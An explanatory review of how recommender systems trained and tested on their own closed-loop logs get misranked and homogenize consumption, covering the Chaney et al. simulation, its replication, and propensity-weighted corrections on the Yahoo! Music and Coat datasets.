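# Algorithmic confounding and degenerate feedback loops in recommender system evaluation

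## How recommenders come to be tested on data they produced

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to look through, such as videos, films or products. Nearly all such systems learn from records of what people did earlier, and researchers mostly judge new systems on records of the same kind. But people can click only on what they come across, and on a large platform an earlier recommender strongly influenced what that was. The records therefore mix what users prefer with what a recommender led them to see or choose. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this mixing algorithmic confounding. If the platform keeps retraining on its own records, the result can be a degenerate feedback loop, in which the cycle drives exposure,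 or even users' interests, towards an extreme.

### What a recommender learns from

The data is a log of interactions. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026), a survey of 517 papers, defines an interaction as a user, an item and some attributes of the event, such as its time and the kind of action. A rating or a like is an explicit signal, because the user states an opinion. A click or a purchase is an implicit signal and weaker evidence of preference, since people click on many things they turn out to dislike. Missing interactions are even harder to interpret, because the log doesn't show whether someone with no record for a film has no interest in it or has never heard of it.

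Learning turns the log into scores. In the general scheme that Chaney and colleagues set out, the system holds a list of numbers for each user and another for each item. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sum is the item's predicted appeal to that user. Then it sorts the catalogue by that sum. Methods differ in where the numbers come from:

- A popularity recommender treats all users alike and scores each item by its count of past interactions, so everybody gets the same list.
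- Content filtering matches an item's tags, such as a film's genre, against a profile of the user.
- Neighbourhood methods find people with similar histories and recommend what those people consumed.
- Matrix factorization treats the log as a huge, mostly empty table with a row per user and a column per item. It searches for short lists of numbers whose products best reproduce the filled cells, then uses the same numbers to predict the empty ones.

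Matrix factorization needs no description of the items. If people who finished one film also tend to finish another, the two films end up with similar numbers. This method is powerful, but its plain form introduces a problem by treating a filled cell as evidence of taste, regardless of why the user came across the item.

### Holdout evaluation

The most realistic way to test a new model is to run it on a live platform and compare users who get it with users who don't. Few academics have a platform, so holdout evaluation serves as an easier substitute. Researchers withhold a random part of a log of users' choices, typically 20%, train the model on the rest, and check how high it ranks the withheld items for the users who chose them. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) describes offline testing on logs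 as the dominant approach in academic research and, in industry, the first test a model must pass before live trials.

Researchers choose the withheld part in several ways. Mancino and colleagues coded 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset and found random holdout in 35.8% of them. Another 21.2% withheld one random interaction per user. Only about 27% split the log by time, training on earlier events and testing on later ones.

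Splitting the log by time keeps the model from training on events that happened after the ones it has to predict, which a random split allows. It does not remove confounding. Users made last week's clicks while looking at last week's recommendations, so however the test data are selected, they still depend on what the deployed recommender (the system that chose what users saw during data collection) showed them. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) argue in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* that a holdout test rewards a new model for mimicking the interactions collected by the deployed one, rather than for meeting users' true preferences.

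### How retraining closes the loop

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe the cycle. The system makes recommendations, collects users' responses, and retrains on those responses before recommending again, so what it shows in the second round depends on what it showed in the first. The usual training procedure pools the rounds and treats them as independent observations. Krauth and colleagues point out that they are independent only if the recommendations were completely random.

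Records from a cycle like this are called closed-loop data. Open-loop data come from a platform that showed items at random, so no recommender shaped them. (Engineers use the terms more broadly, calling any system closed-loop if its output returns as input and open-loop otherwise.) Showing items at random breaks the loop, but it also gives users bad recommendations, so companies seldom do it and open-loop data are scarce.

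For a long time, outsiders could hardly tell how much of a real log a recommender had produced. Jadidinejad and colleagues wrote that no public dataset held enough information to establish where each piece of feedback came from. A later release from the streaming service Yandex Music marks the source of every event. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Yambda-5B*, report that 48.74% of its 4.65 billion listens and 42.30% of its likes came through recommendations, over about eleven months and a million users. The true influence may well be larger, because the label records only how a user reached a track that time, and somebody who searches for a song today may have first heard it through an earlier recommendation. On the other hand, some of the recommended listens would have happened anyway. The percentages therefore don't measure how much the recommender changed what people chose.

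### Two items and a hundred users

In a hypothetical case, a platform has 100 users and two items. The deployed recommender shows item A to 90 users and item B to the other 10. Among the users who see each item, 40% like A and 60% like B. The log therefore holds 36 likes for A and 6 for B.

A model that always recommends A matches 36 of those 42 likes, or 86%, while one that always recommends B matches 6, or 14%. Yet showing A to everybody would please 40 people, and showing B to everybody would please 60. The worse model scores higher even though the data contain no errors. More data would not help, because a million users in the same proportions would give the same result.

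The platform acts on the test result, retrains, and shows only A. The next log contains 40 likes, all for A, so it no longer shows that some users like B. The measured accuracy of "always recommend A" rises from 86% to 100%, while the number of pleased users falls from 42 to 40.

If the platform had instead shown each item to 50 randomly chosen users, the log would contain 20 likes for A and 30 for B, and the better model would score higher.

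| Model | Likes matched, closed-loop log | Likes matched, open-loop log | nDCG, closed-loop log | nDCG, open-loop log | Users pleased out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 86% | 40% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 40 |
| B first | 14% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 60 |

(In this toy world random showing pleases 50 people, more than the deployed recommender does. That is an accident of having two decent items. In a catalogue of millions, most random picks please nobody.)

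A's rate of 36 likes from 90 showings is lower than 6 from 10, but an analyst can see this only if the platform kept a record of its showings. An ordinary interaction log has no row for the 54 people who saw A without liking it.

Even the rates in the example are reliable only because it assumes that the ten people who saw B resemble the other ninety. A real recommender chooses who sees each item. If it had shown B to ten people whose histories marked them as likely fans, and nine had liked it, the log would overstate B's appeal to everyone else. This is confounding in the strict statistical sense. Chaney and colleagues attribute it to users' preferences, which shape both the recommendations, through past behaviour, and what users choose now. Comparing people who saw an item with people who didn't therefore compares two groups that differed before the item appeared.

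### The measures

The nDCG columns report normalised discounted cumulative gain, the field's most common ranking score, which rises when items the user liked are near the top of the list. A liked item adds 1 / log₂(position + 1) points, which is 1 point in position one, 0.63 in position two and 0.29 in position ten. nDCG is the total divided by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. For the closed-loop log, the model that puts A first gets 1 point on each of 36 likes and 0.63 on each of 6, an average of 0.95. The penalty for a wrong order is mild here because the list has only two places. Using nDCG is more refined than counting matches, but it involves the same mistake of treating the logged likes as the truth.

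Kendall's tau compares two rankings, such as those two tests give the same set of models. It is the number of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from -1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and is around 0 for unrelated ones. The example has only one pair, which the closed-loop and open-loop tests put in opposite orders, so tau is -1.

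Parajuli and colleagues ranked 97 configurations of recommendation models by their nDCG on ordinary MovieLens film ratings, then ranked them again using judgments from 51 MovieLens users. These users said how much they wanted to see each film in a pool drawn from several algorithms' recommendations. With a list of ten recommendations, and only films that users very much wanted to see counted as hits, the best of the ordinary test designs reached a Kendall's tau of 0.29. At that value, the two rankings agree on the order of roughly 65 pairs in 100, where chance alone would give 50. The deployed recommender shouldn't be blamed for the whole gap, because the ratings are also very sparse, 51 people is a small group, and wanting to see a film isn't the same as liking it afterwards.

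Propensity is the probability that the deployed recommender showed a given item to a given user. In the first round, it was 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the propensities are known, dividing each item's likes by its propensity corrects the distortion, giving 36/0.9 = 40 for A and 6/0.1 = 60 for B. Inverse propensity scoring is based on this idea. After retraining, B's propensity is zero, so B receives no likes and the sum can't be done for it.

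The two remaining measures describe consumption rather than accuracy. The Jaccard index of two users is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each watched ten films and share five of them, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. In the example, each user is offered one item. If everyone watches theirs, whether or not they like it, a pair of users scores 1 when both got the same item and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is 0.82 in the first round and 1 after retraining.

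The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly consumption is spread over items, from 0 when every item gets the same share towards 1 when a single item gets everything. The 90–10 split gives 0.4 and the 100–0 split gives 0.5, the maximum for two items, though the maximum is close to 1 with thousands. The Gini and Jaccard figures change together here, but they don't have to. If each user watched a different item, every item would have one viewer and both measures would be 0. If half the users watched one set of ten films and the other half watched another ten, the Gini coefficient over those twenty films would still be 0, but users within each half would have watched identical films.

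Utility, the benefit a user actually gets from an item, underlies all of these. Researchers can look it up directly only in simulations and in made-up examples like this one, where someone chose its values.

### Three claims in one example

It is tempting to read the two-item story as one misfortune. It contains three, and they can come apart.

One claim is that closed-loop tests mismeasure models, either by inflating their accuracy or by ranking them wrongly. A test can do the first without the second. Suppose only 30% of people liked B. The first log would hold 36 likes for A and 3 for B, and "always recommend A" would score 92%, compared with 57% if the items had been shown at random. The score is badly inflated, but A really is the better choice, so a team that uses the test only to choose between models would still choose correctly. Misranking is the fault that harms users, and it happens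 only when the log's bias is large enough to outweigh the real difference between the models.

The claim that consumption becomes more alike is about behaviour, so it could hold even if no one ever ran a holdout test. In an example from Krauth and colleagues, one user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance the system shows both of them dramas, both rate the dramas highly, and the retrained system shows more drama. It never tries horror or science fiction, so it models the two users as having the same taste, even though all their ratings are sincere.

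Whether such homogenization is bad depends on the comparison. In the earlier example with items A and B, if everyone who likes A also likes B, no recommender can please more than 60 people, and showing B to everybody achieves that with a Jaccard index of 1. If instead 40 people like only A and the other 60 like only B, a perfect recommender pleases all 100, with an average Jaccard index of 0.52. The same rise in similarity could therefore indicate success in one population and failure in the other. Chaney and colleagues accept that good recommending produces some homogenization, so a study that reports greater similarity must specify the baseline.

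The remaining claim is that the log no longer shows what people would choose without the system. Once the platform shows only A, its data would look the same whether 95% of users liked B or none did, and even a better model could not distinguish the two cases from that log. But a platform that showed B to a few randomly chosen users each week could learn B's appeal while still recommending A to everyone else and keeping consumption nearly uniform. Conversely, a platform that held the 90–10 split for years would keep misranking the two models without its users' consumption becoming any more alike.

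### Leaks into training and leaks into tests

In the example, the deployed recommender's choices distort both the data used to train the next model and the data used to test it. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a systematic review by Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), distinguishes these two effects. When the training data include responses to the system's own recommendations, this amplifies representation bias, in which the data no longer represent the full range of what users might like. When the test set includes the same responses, this reinforces evaluation bias, in which the test no longer represents the conditions it is supposed to represent.

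The distinction builds on a broader scheme in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which sorts loops by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. In a sampling loop, recommendations influence who stays on the platform. In an individual loop, they influence a person's interests, while in a feature loop they influence only the recorded traits that stand in for those interests, such as viewing time. In an outcome loop, they alter the response before anyone observes it. In an ML model loop, they determine which responses enter the data for retraining and testing. The two-item example involves only an ML model loop, because A and B are as likeable at the end as they were at the start. When recommendations change people's tastes, there is also an individual loop, which even a perfect record of showings wouldn't remove.

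Feedback does not always make things worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and one item, with a system that began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As new clicks on recommendations replaced the faulty starting information, the error fell to about zero. The simulation is very simple, and its clicks reflected interest accurately, which can't be assumed elsewhere, but it is enough to show that feedback loops are not harmful by definition. Stoecker and colleagues similarly point out that a loop benefits people when it spreads a really good item to more of them, though it is hard to tell whether the item got attention because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

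Their review also suggests that researchers seldom follow a loop over time. It included only remedies tested over repeated rounds of retraining, in simulation or on live users, and just 24 of 347 records qualified. An earlier survey it cites found that 115 of 127 studies had tested offline without updating the model. The review drew on only two databases and a preprint search, and it catalogues remedies without measuring how large either leak is.

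When a team repairs a system, it matters whether they fix the test data or the training data. If the team keeps the biased training log but tests on random exposure, the A-only model scores 40%. The model is no better than before, but the team can see that something is wrong. If the team instead trains on random exposure and tests on the old closed-loop log, the new model correctly recommends B but scores 14%, so the team discards it.

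## The 2018 simulation that compared recommenders with an ideal one

Chaney and colleagues ran a larger simulation in which, as in the two-item example, the right answers are known. They created 100 users, fixed the benefit each user would get from each item, and tested six recommenders. One of these, the ideal recommender, used the known benefits to rank the items perfectly for each user, and they judged the other five against it. They concluded that retraining on closed-loop data makes users behave more alike without making them better off. The claim about similarity depends on which users are compared, and the claim about benefit depends on how much users know before they choose.

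### How the simulated users choose

The user model adapts one from Schmit and Riquelme's *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (2017). Every item has a utility between 0 and 1 for every user. The user knows part of it, P, before choosing, perhaps from a description or from friends, and discovers the rest only by consuming the item. The platform knows neither part. At each step every user takes exactly one item, the one with the highest value of

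P × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the recommender's list. The exponent imitates the way clicks fall off down a page. Chaney and colleagues based it on research into search advertisements by Jansen, Liu and Simon (2013), which is some way from choosing films, but they report that their results held for other curves too.

Under this rule, an item at rank 10 must look about 6.3 times (10 to the power 0.8) as good as the item at rank 1 before the user will prefer it. At rank 100 the ratio is about 40. Suppose the film at the top of the list has a known utility of 0.1 and the film at rank 10 has a known utility of 0.5. The lower film's utility is multiplied by 0.16, which reduces it to 0.08, so the user takes the film at the top even though they know the other one is five times as good. The same tastes and the same list always lead to the same choice.

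The utilities come from 20 dimensions of taste. Each user and each item has 20 weights that add up to 1, and an item's expected utility for a user is the sum of the products of their matching weights. Some tastes are common among users and others rare, while the items cover all 20 dimensions about evenly. With Chaney and colleagues' settings, a typical item has nearly all its weight on a single dimension, so the dimensions are much like film genres. A horror film has an expected utility of about 0.3 for a user who puts 30% of their weight on horror.

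Users' tastes never change during a run, and no user consumes the same item twice. On average, users know 98% of an item's utility before choosing it. This figure has large consequences, but the paper gives it only in a footnote.

### Training once and training ninety times

Ten new items arrive at every step. At first the system has no recommender and shows the newest items in random order. In the single-training design, this start-up phase lasts 50 steps. The recommender then trains once, and users respond to it for another 50 steps. In the repeated-training design, the start-up phase lasts only ten steps, and the recommender then retrains on all the records so far at each of the remaining 90 steps. In both designs, the system mixes new items into the recommended list to represent items people find without a recommender.

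Both designs therefore last 100 steps, but the paper's description of the set-up gives 1,000 time intervals. This is probably a mistake, since ten new items per step over 100 steps make 1,000 items. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, read it that way when they rebuilt the simulation. Every result is an average over ten random "worlds", each with its own users and items.

The recommenders include popularity, content filtering, matrix factorization and social filtering, which recommends what a user's contacts have consumed. The random recommender lists the available items in random order, and the ideal one ranks them by their true utility for the user.

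The comparison slightly favors content and social filtering. Matrix factorization and popularity learn only from the log. Content filtering also gets tags that Chaney and colleagues derived from the items' true attributes, and social filtering gets a network that they derived from users' true tastes, which connects people with similar tastes. In practice, tags are less complete and friends often like different films.

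### What happened to utility

The preprint, whose contents differ from the version published in 2018, plots users' average utility at each step. Matrix factorization beat random order in total utility when it was trained only once. With retraining at every step, matrix factorization and popularity did worse than random order, while content filtering and social filtering did at least as well. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the tags and the social network keep those two recommenders anchored while the log drifts. That seems right, although the tags and network are unusually reliable here because they come from the true tastes.

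The preprint's phrase about homogenization "without gains in utility" describes a trend over repeated cycles of retraining, in which users' consumption increasingly overlapped and utility did not rise along with it. The phrase can't mean that no recommender helped. It is hard to say how large either change was, because the results appear only as curves in figures.

### More alike than under perfect recommendations

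To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the user whose representation in the recommender is most similar by cosine similarity. They compute the Jaccard index of the items the pair consumed, both under the recommender and in the world where everyone got ideal recommendations, and take the difference.

The subtraction is the best idea in the study. It leaves out the overlap that good recommending produces anyway and counts only the excess.

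With a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and later returned to it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random to see whether the whole population was becoming more alike. Overlap between these pairs again exceeded the ideal for every recommender except the random one. The excess was largest for popularity, smaller for matrix factorization and social filtering, which were similar, and smallest for content filtering.

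### The replication and its one changed line

Lucherini and colleagues wrote a Python toolkit for such simulations and used the 2018 study as a test case. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code, ran 400 trials for each recommender instead of ten, and used a different algorithm for matrix factorization. Their curves resemble the original ones. Homogenization was much greater with repeated training than with a single round, and users who saw random recommendations overlapped about as much as those who saw ideal ones. The original pattern is therefore unlikely to be the result of chance in ten trials or a bug in one program.

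The replication is weaker support than it sounds, though. The original description left many details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after the system has mixed it in once. Lucherini and colleagues tried many readings and chose the one whose results came closest to the original, which made agreement likely. They report only the Jaccard results, so their replication doesn't test the claim about utility.

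One of the discarded attempts is more informative than the final one. In *Simulation as Experiment*, a critique from the same Princeton group, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe first pairing users by their true tastes, which seemed natural because those tastes stay the same throughout a run and across recommenders. This changed only one line of code out of hundreds, but it reversed part of the finding. Matrix factorization and content filtering now homogenized users less than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender homogenized them far more than random order did.

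Winecoff and colleagues call both definitions reasonable, but the original pairing is biased towards finding an excess. If matrix factorization doesn't distinguish between two users, it gives them nearly the same numbers and therefore nearly the same recommendations. Pairing each user with their nearest neighbour in those numbers selects such users. The ideal recommender uses their actual tastes, which may or may not be similar. The subtraction therefore uses pairs selected for their similarity under matrix factorization but not for their similarity under the ideal recommender.

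Random pairing avoids this problem, and the recommenders still produced more overlap than the ideal one under it. Both results make sense if the recommenders distinguish poorly between users' tastes. They would then push users with different tastes towards the same items, which raises the overlap between random pairs, and fail to send users with the same tastes to the same best items, which lowers the overlap between true neighbours. This explanation is inferred from two separate implementations, but if it is right, the problem in this simulation is imprecise recommendations rather than a general tendency to make users more alike.

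| Recommender, retrained at every step | Utility compared with random order | Overlap compared with ideal: partners chosen by the recommender's numbers | Overlap compared with ideal: random partners | Overlap compared with ideal: partners with the most similar true tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Lower | Higher | Higher (largest excess) | Shown only in a figure |
| Matrix factorization | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
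| Social filtering | Equal or higher | Higher | Higher | Shown only in a figure |
| Content filtering | Equal or higher | Higher | Higher (smallest excess) | Lower |

(The last column comes from Winecoff and colleagues and the others from Chaney and colleagues.)

None of these pairings shows whether an individual's own consumption gets narrower, although Chaney and colleagues conclude that it does. Two people can become more alike while each still watches as wide a range of things as before. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated users with noisy impressions of each item's quality and genre, and measured separately how far apart users' average genres were and how much variety each user consumed. Recommenders that learned from past consumption drew the averages together, towards blockbusters, but had little effect on the variety within each user's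 consumption.

### Who loses, and which items gain

Because averages could hide a minority of users who do badly, Chaney and colleagues plotted each user's utility relative to the ideal against their excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. For every recommender, users with lower utility tended to have more excess overlap. The suggested explanation is that describing a user's tastes with a short list of numbers works well for common tastes but badly for rare ones, so a user with rare tastes is placed in a group they don't belong to.

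This is plausible, and it matches the blurring described above. But the plot doesn't identify the users with rare tastes, so it can't confirm that they are the ones who lose utility. It also relies on the recommender's own choice of neighbours. The result appears only as a scatter plot with a fitted line, without a number for how much utility the worst-served users lose.

The published version adds Gini coefficients, but these too appear only in a figure, and Lucherini and colleagues did not recompute them. The study therefore gives no number for how strongly retraining concentrates consumption on a few items.

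### How much a recommender could have helped

On a real site, a recommender can inform people by pointing them to items whose appeal they couldn't have judged themselves. It can also save them effort by making good items easy to find. The simulation gives recommenders almost no opportunity to inform people.

The share of utility that users know averages 98%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Somebody who ignored the order of the list and took the item with the highest known utility would almost always end up within 2% of the best available item, so even a recommender with perfect information could add no more than that. Any larger gain or loss has to come from an item's position in the list, because users in this model will knowingly take a poor item at the top over a good one further down. Chaney and colleagues remark that recommenders would be useless to omniscient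 users, and users who know 98% of the utility are close to omniscient.

The same assumption makes random order a stronger competitor than it would be in practice, because users who can judge every item at a glance will pick the good ones from whatever is near the top. If they knew only a fifth of each item's utility, and that fifth were a poor guide to the rest, random order would serve them much worse, and matrix factorization might well outperform it.

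Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who each choose 20 items out of 200 and start with only a rough belief about how much they will like each one. Consuming an item reveals its value and gives some information about similar items. An item's value combines a part shared by all users with a part specific to the user, and the recommender has access to the shared part. Users who got recommendations ended up better off than users who got none. Their choices also overlapped more, as measured by the average Jaccard index, than those of users without recommendations or users given a recommender with complete information. Excess overlap relative to an ideal therefore appears here too, but with a gain in utility.

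The gain shrank as similar items became more informative about one another, because users could then work out more for themselves. That is the direction one would expect if the 98% holds utility down in the 2018 study. However, Aridor and colleagues' recommender is given the shared values from the start and never retrains on clicks, so their simulation contains no feedback loop. It shows that recommendations can raise both utility and overlap, but not that they would still do so after 90 rounds of retraining on closed-loop data.

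The rule that nobody consumes an item twice also holds utility down. With ten new items per step and 20 genres, a user's favourite genre gains one item every two steps, while the user consumes one item every step. Even the ideal recommender soon runs out of favourites and has to move on to second-best genres. Indeed, the preprint attributes the slow decline in utility after a single round of training to users having consumed the best items. A finite stock also softens mistakes, since a good item that a user misses at step 20 is still available at step 60. Both effects compress the differences between good and bad recommenders. (The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to stop a poor recommender from scoring well by offering one excellent item again and again.)

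Because users' tastes are fixed in the simulation, any change in behaviour must come from the recommender, which makes the results easier to interpret. But fixed tastes also mean that users can't come to love a genre after a recommender introduces it, which would count as a gain, or tire of it after repeated exposure. Chaney and colleagues expected the harm from homogenization to grow if a user's tenth similar item were worth less than the first, but they did not simulate this.

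Chaney and her coauthors generally expected more realistic assumptions to strengthen their findings or leave them unchanged. Three years later, in *Recommendation System Simulations*, Chaney (2021) was more cautious, warning that simple changes to the choice model may drastically alter a simulation's results. She leans towards a model in which users go down the list and take the first item that is good enough. Such users never choose an item they know to be poor over one they know to be excellent just because it ranks higher, unless the poor item meets their standard. She also argues that simulations overstate the influence of recommenders when they leave out other ways people find things, such as search or a friend's advice. In the 2018 study, only the mixed-in new items represent these other ways.

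Chaney points out that no company can deploy an ideal recommender, so she wants simulations to compare options that companies actually have. The ideal baseline is good for separating necessary from unnecessary overlap, but it doesn't show whether a platform's users would be better off if the platform retrained less often or switched its recommender off. Comparing against random order doesn't show this either, since the simulated users still favour whatever is at the top. Later simulations that start from real purchases or listening records can at least replace the invented tastes, though they still need a model of how people choose.

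### A preliminary repair

If retraining on closed-loop data causes the harm, correcting the data before training should undo some of it. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting techniques, which build on the same idea as dividing each like by its propensity. They report that, with repeated training, weighting can raise utility while reducing homogenization. But they give this result only one sentence, call the exploration preliminary, and don't provide numbers or specify which weights they used or for which recommenders.

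If weighting can both reduce the excess overlap and raise utility, then recommenders didn't need that overlap to serve users well, and utility had room to rise even in a simulated world where users know nearly everything. Krauth and colleagues later developed a similar correction that adjusts for the recommender's own past predictions. They found that it can reduce homogenization caused by a feedback loop.

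Schmit and Riquelme also prove that biased feedback can do lasting harm and that unbiased feedback removes it, in the simpler model from which the 2018 study took its users. Users in that model combine their private taste with a public score for each item, which the platform computes by averaging ratings. These averages can keep misleading a constant share of users, however much data arrives. The top-ranked item attracts people who don't especially like it, while the others attract only enthusiasts, so the best item's ratings suffer. If the platform has unbiased ratings and tastes vary enough, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, because people's differing tastes lead them to try every item without the platform prompting them.

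The theorem doesn't transfer directly, because in its model each user visits once and rates honestly, and the platform has to learn a single quality per item rather than a hundred people's tastes. Schmit and Riquelme also suggest getting unbiased ratings by asking users how an item compared with their expectations, which is impossible on a platform that only counts clicks.

### The holdout experiment that the published version left out

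The published paper argues that holdout evaluation favours models resembling the deployed recommender, but only the preprint simulates this. Chaney and colleagues created two identical communities, one served by social filtering and the other by matrix factorization. They trained both models on 80% of each community's log and tested them on the remaining 20%, using nDCG.

Social filtering and matrix factorization each scored higher than the other on the log it had helped to produce, both after a single round of training and after repeated retraining. But the users and their utilities were the same in both communities, and social filtering gave users more true utility in both cases. The holdout test therefore ranked the two models incorrectly on the matrix factorization log. It ranked them correctly on the social filtering log, though that log favoured the better model anyway.

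This is a true misranking, since the order of the two models is reversed. But the experiment is small. It compares only one pair of models, reports their scores only in a chart, and gives one model a social network built from the users' true tastes. Models with more similar inputs might show a smaller reversal or none.

Chaney and colleagues extend the argument to datasets that researchers use. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorization, so they expect such methods to look good on MovieLens data. For the same reason, they expect methods with a popularity component to look good on data from Douban, a Chinese social networking service that promotes popular content. They did not measure either effect, which would require logs in which at least some items were shown to users at random, as in the Yahoo! Music and Coat datasets.

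## Holdout tests against random exposure on Yahoo! Music and Coat

Most public datasets record only what people did on a working platform, so researchers can't check whether a model that does well in a holdout test would also do well on randomly chosen items. The Yahoo! Music and Coat datasets allow this check because the same people rated some items in the ordinary way and others that researchers picked for them at random. Jadidinejad and colleagues scored 104 models on both kinds of ratings. The two resulting rankings agreed fairly well on Yahoo! and poorly on Coat. A correction that groups items by how many ratings they had received brought the rankings closer together, though the reason is less clear.

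### Where the random ratings come from

The Yahoo! ratings come from LaunchCast, an internet radio service. They are closed-loop data, since listeners' ratings influenced what their personal stations played and listeners rated what they heard. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues recruited listeners over three weeks in 2006 and asked each to rate ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. The test set contains these ratings from 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs through normal use of the service.

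Fours and fives were many times rarer among the random ratings than among those from normal use of the radio service. The gap seems to come from which songs got rated rather than from people rating more harshly in a survey, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both ways, and those ratings agreed well. Listeners, as well as the radio service, influenced which songs got rated. About 65% of them said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. For songs they loved, 94% said they gave a rating "very often", compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

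Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) created the Coat data for *Recommendations as Treatments*. They paid 290 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to visit a mock shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The shop had filters, pages and some promoted coats, but Schnabel and colleagues don't describe any recommender that learned from the workers' ratings. The 24 ratings mostly reflect the workers' own browsing, although Jadidinejad and colleagues treat them as closed-loop data.

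Although randomized data from a live video platform now exist, researchers still use the older Yahoo! Music and Coat datasets. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026), for instance, uses both for its unbiased test ratings.

### A verdict that depends on four films

The 104 models come from about a dozen algorithms, ranging from random order and popularity to neural networks. Most algorithms appear in ten sizes, which use between 10 and 100 numbers to represent each user and item. Jadidinejad and colleagues trained every model on 80% of the ordinary ratings and counted a rating of four or five as a like. Only the test data changed, so the comparison separates the effect of non-random exposure in the test data from its effect in the training data.

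They explain the trouble with holdout tests as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate this with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A succeeded in 78% of cases and treatment B in 83%. Yet A did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and B to patients with small ones, which lowered A's overall success rate relative to B's. If both treatments had faced the same mix of stones, A would have succeeded in about 83% of cases and B in about 78%.

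The recommender example compares two models on the MovieLens film ratings. BPR (Bayesian personalized ranking) learns to rank items a user has rated above items sampled at random from the rest. WMF (weighted matrix factorization) fits the whole table of users and items but gives more weight to the filled cells. In the holdout test, BPR had an nDCG over the full ranking of 0.373, against 0.369 for WMF. Jadidinejad and colleagues then split the films by their number of ratings, as a proxy for how often the platform had shown them. On 3,445 films with about 99% of the test ratings, WMF scored higher, 0.350 to 0.339. On the remaining four films, BPR scored higher, 0.695 to 0.418, which was enough to put it ahead overall.

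This isn't strictly Simpson's paradox, because WMF won in only one of the two groups of films, whereas treatment A won in both groups of patients and still lost overall. Surprisingly, four films with 1% of the ratings decided the result. They couldn't have if nDCG were a plain average over ratings, because weighting the two groups by their shares of the ratings gives 0.344 for BPR and 0.351 for WMF.

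The explanation is probably how nDCG combines a user's liked items. Suppose a user liked two of the withheld films, and a model ranks one of them first and the other 1,000th. Scored separately, the films get 1 and 0.1, an average of 0.55. Scored together, they get 1.1 out of a possible 1.63, or 0.67. Combined scoring therefore gives a model more credit for ranking one easy hit near the top, and the easiest hits are films that very many people have rated.

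Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that any reasonable evaluation should prefer WMF because it does better on 99% of the ratings. The MovieLens data alone can't establish this. If users do love those four films, a list that starts with them serves users well, and MovieLens has no random ratings that could show whether they do.

On Yahoo! Music, the holdout test ranked the models incorrectly. BPR beat plain matrix factorization by 0.270 to 0.266 in the holdout test, but matrix factorization won by 0.172 to 0.169 on the randomly chosen songs. Both differences were statistically significant. BPR's holdout win again came from a handful of items. It won by 0.622 to 0.330 on five songs with 8% of the test ratings and lost by 0.218 to 0.250 on the other 995.

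This misranking is real but mild. The gap on random songs is 0.003, about a tenth of the gap on the 995 less exposed songs, so a team that chose BPR would have lost very little. Jadidinejad and colleagues selected the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

### Dividing by the propensity

The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring, which Schnabel and colleagues adapted for recommenders. Its estimate of a model's average score is

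(1/N) × Σ s(u,i) / p(u,i)

where the sum runs over the user–item pairs in the log. The term s(u,i) is what the pair contributes to the score, p(u,i) is its propensity, and N is the number of all possible pairs, including those missing from the log. A pair with a propensity of 0.1 has one chance in ten of entering the log, and counts ten times if it does. On average, every pair therefore counts exactly once.

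In the two-item example, this division turned 36 logged likes for A into 36/0.9 = 40 and 6 for B into 6/0.1 = 60.

Schnabel and colleagues showed that the method can correct a wrong ranking when the propensities are known. They filled in a MovieLens table with predicted ratings so that every rating was known, then revealed 5% of the table, favouring high ratings as real logs do. Two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026. The uncorrected test estimated these errors as 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order. The corrected test matched the true errors to three decimal places.

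This weighting increases the variance of the estimate. Each like for B counts as ten, so one more or one fewer like among its ten viewers changes the estimate by ten people. If 40% of users like A and 60% like B, A would still come out ahead by chance about 11% of the time. If the platform had shown B to only two people, the estimate for B could only be 0, 50 or 100. Schnabel and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows with the squares of the terms s/p, so a few very small propensities can dominate the bound.

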